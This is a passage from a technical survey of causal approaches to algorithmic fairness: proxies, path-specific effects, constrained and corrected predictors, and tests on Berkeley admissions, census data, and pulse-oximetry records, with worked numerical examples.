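Researchers using this approach must decide when the decision-maker perceives the attribute. Kohler-Hausmann describes a lawsuit against a sheriff in North Carolina. An expert for the US government analysed 20,059 records of traffic stops to estimate how being Latino affected what happened after a stop. The judge objected that the analysis did not control for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the officers. But if officers perceive ethnicity when they stop a car, their response to it may affect the driver's behaviour, which would make that behaviour a mediator. Controlling for it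 could hide part of the effect of ethnicity.

Anything that happened before the perception, such as an applicant's schooling, cannot be a mediator. The approach can therefore test for an arrow from perceived race to the decision, but not for influence through earlier disadvantage. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that we still have to say what race is before we can say what someone perceives. Mossé and colleagues add that perceptions of race are bound up with perceptions of names and education, which brings back the problem of separating race from its mediators and proxies.

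A related reply is that names are signals of race. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argues that such names can be effects of race without being part of it. Mossé and colleagues respond that we would have to say the same about education, class and every other supposed component of race. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, which amounts to rejecting the third premise rather than answering the objection.

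Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experiments varying the name on a résumé can reveal discrimination, but argues that they do not isolate an effect of race alone, since a name can change how an employer interprets everything else on the résumé. On this account, the experiments are convincing because most people think employers should treat applicants with the same credentials alike, whatever their race.

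### Modelling the components

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks" and suggest changing one stick at a time, such as a person's neighbourhood or dialect. Kohler-Hausmann objects that changing one component could change what the others mean.

Mossé and colleagues develop the idea with two causal models, one more detailed than the other. Suppose a bird pecks at anything red. The detailed model has shades such as crimson and cyan, and the coarser one has only red and blue. Crimson does not cause red, so no arrow connects them. A separate rule specifies which shades count as red. Similarly, race can be a coarse description of many detailed features, and changing someone's race means changing enough of those features for the description to change. Modularity has to hold within each model, but not between them.

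The method works well only if different ways of changing the features have roughly the same effect. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé changes the applicant's most likely race, and so does replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. If changing the name lowered the callback rate by 3 percentage points and changing the university lowered it by 8, race would not have a single effect on callbacks. Mossé and colleagues regard whether the effects are similar as largely an empirical question.

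This answers the claim that race cannot be a cause, but department still cannot be a mediator if it is a component of sex. It would then belong in the detailed model, and no arrow could run from sex to department. Designating department as an acceptable influence would mean allowing one component of sex to influence the outcome.

We also have to decide which components to change. In 2020 the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man whose employer fired him for being gay. The majority reasoned that a woman attracted to men would have kept her job, so the employer had discriminated based on sex. The dissenting judges replied that a woman attracted to women would also have lost hers. The two sides disagreed about whether to keep sexual orientation fixed when changing the person's sex, which Mossé and colleagues regard as partly a moral choice.

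### The attribute as a classification at birth

Alternatively, A can stand for the group recorded at a person's birth. Someone's sex on a birth certificate and their choice of department twenty years later are separate events in a definite order, so an arrow from the first to the second makes sense. Schooling, neighbourhood and occupation can then all be mediators.

The disadvantage of defining A as classification at birth is that so much of a person's life comes after it. Kohler-Hausmann points out that living as a black man in the United States formed every aspect of the comedian Eddie Murphy. A version of him classified as white at birth would differ in countless unknown ways. The classification and later outcomes may also share causes, such as the parents' circumstances. The classification also differs from the social category that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think discrimination is about,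 although it may be enough for studying how disadvantage arises.

In a 2014 paper that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson see "no reasonable hypothetical interventions on race" and consider intervening on a mediator instead. They ask how much of a health gap would remain if black people had the same distribution of family and neighbourhood socioeconomic status as white people. In the earlier example of the employer who considers sex and degrees, the gap would shrink from 32 points to 28 if women had relevant degrees as often as men. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that race would have the same relationship to health in a society that had changed so much.

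### Intervening on proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues agree that interventions on race or gender are hard to conceptualise, and propose intervening on proxies for A, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. In their framework, a proxy is any descendant of A that we choose to call one, although they have in mind a clearly defined, observable variable that should not affect the prediction.

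A variable V exhibits potential proxy discrimination if V is not itself a proxy and at least one directed path from A to V passes through a proxy. A predictor has no proxy discrimination based on a proxy Q if, for all values q and q′,

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(Q = q)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(Q = q′))

For a numerical score, the whole distribution must be the same. The word "potential" is there because influences can cancel. Suppose A = 1 for men and Q = 1 for applicants with a man's name. Recruiters rate applicants by X = 3A + 2Q + N, where 3A is the influence of sex through work experience and 2Q is a bonus for a man's name.

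| Employer's score | Change when Q goes from 0 to 1 | Potential proxy discrimination | Proxy discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 points | Yes | Yes |
| X − 2Q | 0 points | Yes | No |

An employer who uses X alone commits proxy discrimination even without looking at names, because the recruiters looked at them. The score X − 2Q removes the bonus but keeps the 3 points that come through work experience, which the definition allows.

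An auditor can change a name without deciding what it would mean to change someone's sex, and the formula for proxy discrimination does not mention the attribute A. Kasirzadeh and Smart nevertheless say their criticism of counterfactual fairness also applies to Kilbertus and colleagues. This seems right about potential proxy discrimination, which requires a causal path from A to the proxy. If names are part of what constitutes race, no such path exists. The formula for proxy discrimination avoids this problem, but we still need some idea of what A is to decide which variables are its proxies.

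### The sceptical and benevolent defaults

The path condition takes the sceptical view of A's influence, and the rule against potential proxy discrimination takes the benevolent view, which allows any path that avoids the proxies. Suppose an employer designates work experience as a mediator, labels first names as proxies, and puts career breaks on neither list. If sex influences all three and past employers favoured men's names when hiring, the graph could contain these paths:

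| Path | Sceptical view | Benevolent view |
|---|---|---|
| Sex → experience → Ŷ | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sex → name → Ŷ | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sex → career break → Ŷ | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Sex → name → experience → Ŷ | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Sex → Ŷ | Forbidden | Allowed |

An employer who looks only at career breaks passes the benevolent test and fails the sceptical one. The results are reversed for an employer who looks only at experience.

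In the last row, the benevolent view surprisingly allows the most direct form of discrimination, because no proxy lies on the arrow from sex to Ŷ. We can forbid this discrimination by treating the sex recorded on the application form as a proxy for the applicant's actual sex. This fits Kilbertus and colleagues' observation that in practice we often have only imperfect measurements of A.

"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" defends the benevolent view on the grounds that the protected attribute A may influence many variables in complicated ways, so allowing only a few designated ones could be too restrictive. But if the list of allowed variables is incomplete, the sceptical view may exclude harmless features. If the list of proxies is incomplete, the benevolent view may let in proxies that nobody thought of, and this risk grows with the number of inputs.

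### Proxies that the attribute does not influence

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, object that a proxy need not be a descendant of A. They give two examples in which religion is the sensitive attribute:

- **Parents' religion** is a good proxy for a person's own religion, but it is a cause of it. A bank that based its decisions on parents' religion would satisfy the path condition with no designated mediator.
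- **Religious holidays** are an effect of religion in the real world. But if a bank infers them from social media, its own model may contain no arrow from religion to holidays. Changing the religion in an applicant's file would not change their posts, so a test that did this would not detect the proxy.

They propose that a regulator look for proxies statistically. If M stands for the inputs that the regulator allows and Q for other inputs, the bank passes if

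|P(A = a | M = m) − P(A = a | Q = q, M = m)| / sd(A) < ε

where sd(A) is the standard deviation of A and ε is a threshold. The regulator checks this for every combination of inputs and values with enough applicants, including combinations with no allowed inputs. Roughly, the other inputs must not reveal much about A beyond what the allowed inputs already do. Combinations matter because pet ownership, for example, could be equally common among men and women but related to salary only among men. It would then reveal nothing about sex by itself, but something when combined with salary.

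The regulator also has to check how the bank computes its inputs. Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank that may use salaries and changes the last digit of each salary to 0 for men and 1 for women, so that the salary reveals every applicant's sex.

The statistical test detects parents' religion because it ignores the direction of the arrows. For the same reason, it can flag features that most people would not call proxies. In the first hiring example, region affects both religion and test scores. Half of all applicants have A = 1, compared with 62 percent of those who pass the test. The difference is 0.24 standard deviations, so if the regulator set the threshold below that, the test score would count as a proxy for religion unless it was on the list of allowed inputs.

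## Building predictors that keep only the permitted influence, and what it costs

Once someone has designated the mediators, a designer can try to satisfy the path condition by choosing which inputs the predictor uses. But many useful features carry both permitted and forbidden influence. An interviewer's rating, for example, may depend on both the applicant's training and the interviewer's bias. An employer that drops the rating to keep out the bias also loses the information the rating carries about training.

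### The linear case

Kilbertus and colleagues show what a designer can do when every influence is linear. Suppose A is 1 for men and 0 for women, M is years of training (the designated mediator), and X is the interviewer's rating. The employer computes a score from M and X:

M = α_M·A + N_M

X = α_X·A + β·M + N_X

Ŷ = λ_M·M + λ_X·X

Substituting the second equation into the third gives

Ŷ = (λ_M + λ_X·β)·M + λ_X·α_X·A + λ_X·N_X

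The term with M carries the permitted influence, and the term with A carries the forbidden influence along A → X → Ŷ. N_X is whatever else the interviewer noticed, such as how well the applicant answered. Let α_X = 2, β = 1 and λ_X = 0.5. Interviewers then rate men two points too high, which adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 point to a man's score.

If A is not an input, the only general way to remove this point is to set λ_X to zero. That also cuts the permitted path A → M → X → Ŷ. In a linear model the employer can make up for the lost path by giving training more weight, but it cannot recover N_X.

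If A is an input, the employer can add a term λ_A·A to the score and set λ_A = −λ_X·α_X = −1. The score becomes λ_M·M + 0.5(X − 2A), so the employer in effect takes two points off each man's rating before using it. The score keeps the rating's information about training and interview answers.

However, the forbidden arrows remain, as in the earlier cancellation model, and only their effects cancel. The score therefore violates the path condition, although it satisfies the variant in which we redraw M for everyone. The effects would also stop cancelling if the interviewers' bias changed. If the employer hired unbiased interviewers but kept the formula, every man would lose a point for no reason.

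The correction may also raise legal problems, because a man and a woman with the same training and the same rating get scores one point apart.

The employer also has to estimate the bias correctly. Kilbertus and colleagues give a similar rule for removing a proxy's influence, and warn against estimating that influence by simply comparing people with different values of the proxy. In the earlier example, recruiters' ratings were X = 3A + 2Q + N, where Q = 1 for applicants with a man's name. Suppose 90 percent of applicants with a man's name are men, and 10 percent of the others are. The two groups' average ratings then differ by 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4 points. An employer who subtracted 4.4 points instead of 2 would also offset most of the influence through work experience, which it meant to keep.

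To see what the restrictions cost, suppose the employer wants to predict a manager's later evaluation, Y = M + 0.5X + N_Y. (Managers read the interview file, so the interviewers' bias carries over into the label.) Half the applicants are men, men have one more year of training on average, and each noise term has variance 1. The best scores, apart from a constant, are as follows:

| Restriction | Best score | Mean squared error | Gap between men and women |
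|---|---|---|---|
| None | M + 0.5X | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| Forbidden influence removed, A not an input | 1.7M | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| Forbidden influence removed, A an input | 1.2M + 0.5X − A | 1.20 | 1.7 |

Using A as an input avoids more than half of the loss. But both restricted scores overstate the effect of training. A year of training adds 1.5 points to the evaluation, including its effect through the rating, but adds 1.7 points to each restricted score. Men have more training, so the fitting procedure uses training as a partial substitute for sex. The employer could keep the effect at 1.5 points by using M + 0.5X − A, which has a slightly larger error of 1.25.

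### Constrained fitting

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, propose a method that does not depend on one particular set of equations:

1. Someone decides which paths are unfair.
2. The designer expresses the effect along those paths in terms of the model's parameters.
3. The designer fits the model to the data as closely as possible, while keeping that effect between two limits near zero.

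*Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* explains that the fitted model describes a "fair world" that resembles the real one but lacks the unfair influence. New applicants still come from the real world, so their features contain that influence. Nabi and Shpitser therefore average over the affected features instead of using each applicant's own values. In the interview example, this means averaging over the ratings, so everyone with the same training gets the same score.

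In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) report the loss of accuracy on Adult, the census dataset used to predict income. The unfair paths are the direct path from sex to income and all those from sex through marital status. Keeping the unfair effect close to zero (an odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05) reduced accuracy from 82 to 72 percent. Chiappa and Gillam elsewhere give 74 percent as the accuracy of a dummy classifier on this dataset, so the constrained model had lost practically all its predictive value.

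Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, avoid the averaging. They start from the best unrestricted prediction s(z) for a person with attribute and features z, and derive a formula for the most accurate prediction whose unfair effect is zero. For squared error it is

s*(z) = s(z) − θ · D(z) / E[D²]

Here θ is the unfair effect in the original predictions, and D(z) measures how much that effect changes when we change the prediction for people with characteristics z. The formula changes predictions most where doing so reduces the effect most. The mean squared error rises by θ²/E[D²].

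The simplest case has no features except A. If a share p of people have A = 1, then D is 1/p for them and −1/(1 − p) for everyone else, so E[D²] = 1/(p(1 − p)). Suppose θ is 10 points. If the groups are the same size, predictions fall by 5 points for people with A = 1 and rise by 5 for everyone else. If only a tenth of people have A = 1, their predictions fall by 9 points and everyone else's rise by 1. The smaller group's predictions change more because the larger change then affects fewer people.

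### An effect of zero on average

With a mediator, the formula can have stranger results. Recall the employer who considers sex and whether applicants have a relevant degree, and whose decisions have a natural direct effect of 22 points in favour of men. Suppose a model learns to predict those decisions, half the applicants are men, and only the direct effect is unfair. For women, D = −2. For men, D is 2 multiplied by the share of women with the same degree status and divided by the share of men with it, which is 1.33 for men with a relevant degree and 3 for men without one. The third column of the table gives the predictions that result:

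| | Original prediction | Average direct effect removed | Same prediction for both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, no relevant degree | 30% | 14.8% | 24% |
| Women, no relevant degree | 20% | 30.2% | 24% |
| Men, relevant degree | 80% | 73.2% | 64% |
| Women, relevant degree | 40% | 50.2% | 64% |

The natural direct effect is now zero because it averages over women's degrees: 0.6 × (14.8 − 30.2) + 0.4 × (73.2 − 50.2) = 0. But sex still affects every prediction. Men with a relevant degree are still 23 points ahead of equally qualified women, and men without one are now 15 points behind women without one. Removing the arrow A → Ŷ, as in the last column, raises the mean squared error by 0.020, compared with 0.011 for the average constraint. The average constraint adds less error because it leaves most of the direct influence in place and makes it cancel across people.

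Nabi and Benkeser acknowledge that under such constraints most of the correction falls on some people, while others' predictions hardly change. They suggest that constraints within groups of similar people may sometimes be more suitable. In the example, a separate constraint for each degree status would rule out the third column.

They also tested the method on simulated data with a known unfair effect of about 0.96. When all the fitted models had the right form, the remaining effect approached zero as the sample grew from 100 to 1,600 people. When the outcome model was wrong, the method still worked in large samples if it measured the effect in the model's predictions. It failed if it measured the effect in the observed outcomes, because that effect then differed from the one in the predictions, which needed correcting.

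### Correcting a person's features

Chiappa and Gillam leave the fitted model as it is and change its input features. For each new person, the method works out the noise terms, recomputes the features with A set to a baseline value on the unfair links only, and predicts from the new features.

In the interview example, a man with three years of training and a rating of 7 has noise terms N_M = 3 − 1 = 2 and N_X = 7 − 2 − 3 = 2. Women are the baseline, so if the unfair link is A → X, his rating becomes 3 + 2 = 5, his training stays at 3, and his score falls from 6.5 to 5.5. If the unfair link is A → M, his training becomes 2, which lowers his rating to 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 even though the link A → X keeps its original value, and his score falls to 5.

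The method keeps the individual variation in a person's features, which averaging discards, by assuming that the person's noise terms would be the same if A were different. No data can confirm this assumption, as Silva showed with the argument about the correlation ρ.

A wrong model also causes trouble. If the true equation contains an influence of A that the fitted one lacks, the estimated noise absorbs that influence, and the correction leaves it in place. Chiappa and Gillam therefore use neural networks with a hidden variable for each feature that needs correcting, and add a penalty when the hidden variables have different distributions in the two groups. They used the same variables and unfair paths on Adult as Nabi and Shpitser. The penalty began after 5,000 training steps:

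| Training steps | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Difference between the sexes in the hidden variable for marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.9% | 81.7% | 611 |
| 8,000 | 82.9% | 80.2% | 7 |
| 15,000 | 82.7% | 79.4% | 3 |
| 20,000 | 80.6% | 74.0% | 3 |

The correction probably removes too little in the first row, even though that row looks best, because the hidden variable still differs greatly between men and women. At 8,000 steps that difference has almost vanished, and the method loses less than 3 points of accuracy, compared with 10 points for constrained fitting. By 20,000 steps, the penalty has also destroyed most of the useful information.

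The loss of accuracy was smaller in two other tests. Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley data to favour men and predicted admission with the direct influence of sex removed. Their model was 67.1 percent accurate, compared with 67.9 percent for a model that used only department and 71.6 percent for one that used department and sex. They also removed the direct influence of sex, and its influence through savings and housing, from predictions on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. The final accuracy was 76 percent with or without the correction.

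### Images

Both approaches need a model of how A influences each feature, which is impractical for images with many thousands of pixels. *SPARC* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for data such as chest X-rays. In its graph, A affects the image both directly and through the disease, and only the influence through the disease is legitimate. This is the path condition with the true label as the designated mediator, in a setting where the label actually causes the features.

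They prove that the average direct effect is zero if X ⊥ A | Y, meaning that the image gives no information about A once we know the disease. The same independence guarantees equalized odds for any prediction that uses only the image. To approach it, they train several neural networks:

1. One network learns a compact summary that keeps as much of the image's information as possible.
2. A second network adds a mask to each image, and a third tries to guess A from the masked image and the true diagnosis.
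3. These two train against each other. The masking network learns to defeat the guesses without spoiling the diagnosis.

Tian and colleagues used two collections of chest X-rays, with more than 370,000 and 224,000 images, and a lung cancer dataset. They report a better balance of accuracy and fairness than earlier methods achieved.

However, their fairness measures are gaps in selection rates and error rates, which cannot show whether any influence remains along the direct path. The proof connects the two only if the disease and the image have no unobserved common causes. If age affects both, A can influence the image directly even though the two are independent given the disease, because the influence may cancel the association that conditioning on the disease creates. Also, even when the third network fails to guess A, another network might succeed.

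### Dividing the loss among paths

A designer who removes several influences may want to know how much each removal reduces accuracy. In the interview example, sex raises the evaluation by 1 point through the interviewers' bias and by 1.5 points through training. We can correct the employer's score for either influence or both, keeping each person's noise terms and adjusting the constant. Removing an effect of size e from an accurate score raises the mean squared error by e² times the variance of A, and that variance is 0.25 here.

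| Order of removal | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, then training | 0.25 | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| Training, then bias | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.56 |

The order matters, as it does for the parts of the demographic parity gap. Removing the interviewers' bias adds 0.25 to the error if we do it first and 1.00 if we do it second, because the error grows with the square of the total effect removed.

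If the training path is permitted, the relevant cost is 0.25, because the employer never removes A's influence along that path. Comparing an unrestricted predictor with one that A does not influence at all would give a cost six times as large.

The losses from removing different influences can also offset each other. If interviewers were biased against men by just enough to cancel men's advantage in training, removing both influences would cause no loss, while removing either one alone would cause a loss of 0.56.

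### Policies that every decision maker would reject

A college or an employer cares about accuracy mainly because of what its decisions achieve. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) compares policies by their results. In its main example, a college can admit half of its applicants. Each decision maker values an applicant by the chance that the applicant would graduate if admitted, plus a bonus λ ≥ 0 if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if the college could adopt another that is better for every decision maker, whatever their λ.

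They consider policies for which changing A along the unfair paths leaves the admission rate the same at every level of W, where W is some summary of an applicant's features. Counterfactual fairness is the special case in which every path is unfair and W consists of all the features. The theorem has four conditions:

- **Agreement within groups.** Decision makers agree about which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank the applicants in each group. They may disagree about how to compare applicants from different groups.
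- **Suitable applicants.** Every group can include people worth admitting.
- **Several levels of W.** W has a finite number of values, and at least two of them can occur in every group.
- **No ties.** The values that decision makers would assign to a person under each version of A have a joint probability density, so no sizeable set of people shares exactly the same value.

Under these conditions, for almost every distribution of applicants, every policy that satisfies the fairness requirement is strongly Pareto dominated.

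The proof starts from the fact that an undominated policy must set a threshold for each group and admit everyone above it. With two groups, there are only two thresholds to choose. The admissions budget and the fairness requirement at each level of W together impose more than two conditions, so two thresholds can satisfy them all only by coincidence. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem is not limited to causal definitions. The theorem as stated does not cover a constraint on a single average effect, like Nabi and Benkeser's, because such a constraint has no separate levels of W.

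### When fairness requires a lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the underrepresented group. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test score. It regards the path race → opportunities → test score → admission as unfair because it bypasses preparation. If W consists of race and test score, the college can meet the requirement only by giving every applicant the same chance of admission.

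This is because fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance over all the test scores the applicant might have had as a member of the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, that average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. So if that applicant might have had any score, everyone in the other group must have the maximum chance too. The same argument in the other direction shows that everyone in the applicant's own group must also have it. If the college also considered age, which race does not influence in this model, it could select by age but still not by test score.

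The lottery is dominated because the college could instead admit the half of each group with the highest test scores. Each group would have as many places as before, but more students would graduate. The college could then give a few more places to the underrepresented group and still have more graduates than under the lottery.

The argument fails if race shifts everyone's score by the same amount, because the college can then use thresholds that differ by that amount. The linear correction works for the same reason. The interviewers' bias is exactly two points for every man, so subtracting two points gives the rating each man would have received without it. Keeping useful individual information while satisfying the strictest requirement therefore depends on assuming that the effect is uniform, which Nilforoshan and colleagues expect to be rare and which data cannot confirm.

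There are two replies to the theorem. First, it assumes that decision makers care only about graduates and diversity, so it doesn't cover someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to influence admission along a certain path. Second, the dominating policies may set a different threshold for each group, which is a direct use of race that many people reject. These replies are a persuasive defense of a policy that gives up a few graduates to remove an unfair influence. They are a much weaker defense of a lottery that ignores academic preparation, which the college itself considers a legitimate mediator.

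Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather put preferences such as diversity directly into the objective than restrict which policies are allowed. They concede that this requires people to state those preferences and someone to estimate the effects of each decision.

### Accuracy in a world without the unfair path

All the accuracy losses above come from comparing predictions with real-world labels, which the unfair path may also have influenced. A designer can instead compare predictions with labels from the fair world, as Anthis and Veitch do in their tests on an unbiased population.

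In the interview example, the fair world is one in which interviewers have no bias, so a man's rating is two points lower and his evaluation one point lower. The table gives mean squared errors, after setting each score's constant to match the average evaluation:

| Score | Real evaluations | Fair-world evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted: M + 0.5X | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Refitted under the restriction: 1.2M + 0.5X − A | 1.20 | 1.05 |
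| Corrected: M + 0.5X − A | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The order is reversed in the fair world, where the corrected score has the smallest possible error, although it has the largest error against real evaluations. Refitting seemed to recover some accuracy because it used training as a substitute for sex, which is a mistake when the bias does not exist.

Nobody has fair-world labels, so the last column follows from the equations and is only as reliable as they are. Whether the employer loses anything by using fair-world evaluations as its target depends on what the removed influence was. If managers merely overrated men, the fair-world evaluations describe people's work better than the real ones, and the employer loses nothing. But if men learned more because earlier employers gave them better assignments, the fair-world score would predict what women could have achieved with those assignments. An employer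 who hired by it would then get less work done, though fairness may justify that loss.

Changing the target does not solve the problem with the admissions lottery either. Preparation affects graduation in both worlds, so even in the fair world the lottery would admit fewer future graduates than a policy based on test scores.

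## What data can show about a path condition

Every correction in the previous section relied on a causal graph and on estimates of effects within it. A claim about A's influence on a prediction can therefore fail in three ways:

- **The graph is wrong.** It might lack an arrow or an unobserved common cause.
- **The effect is impossible to compute.** Even with the right graph, the recorded variables may be compatible with effects of very different sizes.
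- **The estimate is imprecise.** In a small sample, chance alone can produce a large effect.

More data of the same kind would make estimates more precise, but even an unlimited sample would not distinguish the wealth model from the record model, since they generate identical data. The designer of a predictor at least knows which arrows point into Ŷ, because they come from the predictor's inputs. When people make the decisions, as at Berkeley, those arrows are uncertain too.

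### Testing for a direct arrow at Berkeley

Bhadane and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the graph for Berkeley has no arrow from sex (A) to admission (Ŷ). That hypothesis is the path condition with department (M) as the designated mediator.

If no unobserved common causes link the variables, the hypothesis implies conditional parity, Ŷ ⊥ A | M. A clear gap between men and women within any department would refute the hypothesis, but finding no gap would not confirm it, because influences can cancel. Bhadane and colleagues call the question "undecidable" in that case. They accept Bickel and colleagues' finding of no significant gaps within departments, but that finding covered 85 departments, and the largest ones look different. In department 1, women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's, a gap of about four standard errors that is hard to attribute to chance. Without unobserved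 common causes, we would have to conclude that sex did influence admission there, in women's favour.

But it is plausible that where people apply and whether they get in have common causes. Kruskal suggested state of residence, and Bhadane and colleagues add technical skills. Department is then a collider, as in the imaginary college where qualifications influenced where people applied, so gaps between men's and women's admission rates can appear within departments even if the committees ignore sex. For example, the women who applied to department 1 may have been better qualified than the men.

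A weaker test is still possible. Suppose sex has no direct influence. Each applicant then either would or would not get into department m, whether they are a man or a woman. If sex also shares no causes with the other variables, the share of people who would get in is the same for both sexes. Call it q. Men who apply to department m and get in make up at most q of all men, and women who apply there and get rejected make up at most 1 − q of all women. With A = 1 for men, it follows that

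P(M = m, Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) + P(M = m, Ŷ = 0 | A = 0) ≤ 1

The same holds with the sexes exchanged. These are Pearl's instrumental-variable inequalities, and a violation in any department would show that sex directly influences Ŷ. Bhadane and colleagues prove that any data satisfying the inequalities fit some model without the arrow A → Ŷ, so no sharper test is possible with these three variables.

They applied the test to Berkeley's six largest departments. They drew a million possible sets of values for the true probabilities, in proportion to how well each set fits the data, and none violated the inequalities. They concluded that these data cannot show whether Berkeley's admissions were fair.

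The test could hardly have had any other result, because each sum in the inequalities is at most the share of men who applied to the department plus the share of women who did. The highest total is for department 3, which received applications from 12 percent of the men and 32 percent of the women, which add up to 44 percent. The inequalities would therefore hold even if every department had admitted all the men and rejected all the women. A model without the arrow could fit even that pattern, under the far-fetched assumption that each person would get into the department they would choose as a man but not into the one they would choose as a woman.

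The range of possible effects is correspondingly wide. Being a man instead of a woman could change a person's chance of getting into department 1 by anywhere from −80 to +84 percentage points, according to a formula that Bhadane and colleagues reproduce.

They also applied the method to 5,239 PhD students at a Dutch university. The university awarded a distinction to 6.6 percent of the men and 3.7 percent of the women, and a difference remained within academic fields. If nothing affects both choice of field and the award, sex must have influenced the award directly. If something does, the data again cannot show whether it did. To learn more, researchers would have to record the common causes, such as earlier grades, or change the stated sex on real application files and compare the decisions.

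### The standard fairness model

A graph with more variables raises more questions. With seven variables there are 21 pairs, and a full graph needs a decision about each. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, reduce the work with a template they call the standard fairness model. It has four parts:

- **The sensitive attribute**, A.
- **Confounders**, C, which A does not influence but which may be associated with it.
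- **Mediators**, M, which A may influence.
- **The outcome**, which can be either Y or Ŷ.

The confounders may influence the mediators, and all the other variables may influence the outcome. The user sorts the variables into these groups but does not have to say how the variables within a group affect one another. For COMPAS, juvenile offences and the seriousness of the charge are both mediators, and the user does not have to decide whether one influences the other.

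If the model is right, we can compute the natural direct effect from ordinary records by applying the earlier formula at each level of the confounders and averaging the results, weighted by each level's share of the population. Similar calculations give the indirect and spurious effects. Grouping paths into direct, indirect and spurious is too coarse for a path condition that designates only some of the mediators, because a path could run through both a designated mediator and an undesignated one, in either order.

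The model also requires two substantial assumptions. The first is that the groups have no hidden common causes, except for unobserved causes that A and the confounders may share. This rules out Kruskal's objection by assumption. The second is that the variables are sorted into the correct groups, which can be hard. Plečko and Bareinboim give a person's zip code as an example of a confounder, but race may well influence where someone can live.

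Two analyses of the Adult census data show how much the sorting matters. Both come from *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool based on the standard fairness model. Both analyses measure how much more likely women are than men to have a low income.

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Relationship, native country |
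| Mediators | Working hours | Working hours, occupation |
| Gap between women and men | About 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct effect | About 16 points | −0.5 points |

In the first analysis, most of the gap is a direct effect of sex. In the second, 97 percent of it is spurious, and Berarducci and colleagues find "no substantial discrimination". (The gap itself should not depend on the sorting. Their tool smooths the data, which may explain the difference.)

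The second conclusion is hard to defend. "Relationship" records a person's place in the household, with values such as husband and wife, so sex influences it and it cannot be a confounder. If we treated it as a mediator instead, most of the supposedly spurious gap would become indirect. The estimates would still be imprecise, because hardly any women are recorded as husbands and the men in that category have almost nobody to be compared with.

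### Graphs learned from data

One can try to infer the graph instead of drawing it by hand. Discovery algorithms search for a graph that fits the data, for instance by testing which variables are independent given others. Most rely on faithfulness or a similar assumption.

In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) examined how the choice of graph affects a fairness analysis. They used records of 299 heart failure patients, with sex as the sensitive attribute and death as the outcome. A medical expert helped them draw a benchmark graph with 27 links between variables. Four discovery algorithms each found 6 to 10 of these links and proposed 1 to 4 others.

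They then estimated the effects of sex on death with the expert's graph and with a graph from one of the algorithms, FCI, which is designed to allow for unobserved common causes:

| | Expert's graph | Discovered graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −6.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Indirect effect | −4.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Spurious effect | Small and negative | Small and negative |
| Standard deviation of direct and indirect effects | Over 39 points | Under 10 points |

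The direct and indirect effects changed sign, but the standard deviations are so large that the reversal could easily be due to chance. The audit is better evidence of a change in how the variables were classified. In the discovered graph, ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, was the only remaining mediator. The contributions of all the other variables moved from the indirect effect to the spurious effect. Someone who considers indirect effects unfair and spurious ones acceptable would therefore reach different verdicts with the two graphs.

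The expert's graph isn't a reliable standard either. It reflects one expert's views and the medical literature, and it contains cycles, which a causal graph isn't supposed to have. Nagesh and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

### Oxygen readings in intensive care

Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to measure oxygen in the blood, tend to read too high for patients with dark skin, so a patient can be dangerously short of oxygen while the reading looks safe. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much race influences the use of mechanical ventilation through oxygen measurements.

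They extended the standard fairness model by splitting the mediators in two. M₁ contains laboratory results and vital signs such as breathing rate. M₂ contains the oximeter reading, the more accurate oxygen level from a blood sample, and the difference between them. The confounders are age, sex and scores for the patient's health before intensive care. With A = 0 for white patients and A = 1 for black patients, the effect is

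E[Ŷ(1)] − E[Ŷ(1, M₂(0, M₁(1)))]

The second term describes patients whose treatment and other measurements are what they would be if the patients were black, but whose oxygen measurements respond to race as if the patients were white. The difference is the effect along the path A → M₂ → Ŷ. This path separates from the others at A, so there is no recanting witness.

The data come from two collections of American hospital records, eICU, which covers many hospitals, and MIMIC-IV, which covers one hospital in Boston. Zhang and colleagues included stays of at least 24 hours with an oximeter reading and a blood sample taken within five minutes of it. The table gives the estimated effects with 95 percent confidence intervals.

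| | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 37,222 | 4,897 |
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.21 points (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 points (−0.56 to −0.36) |
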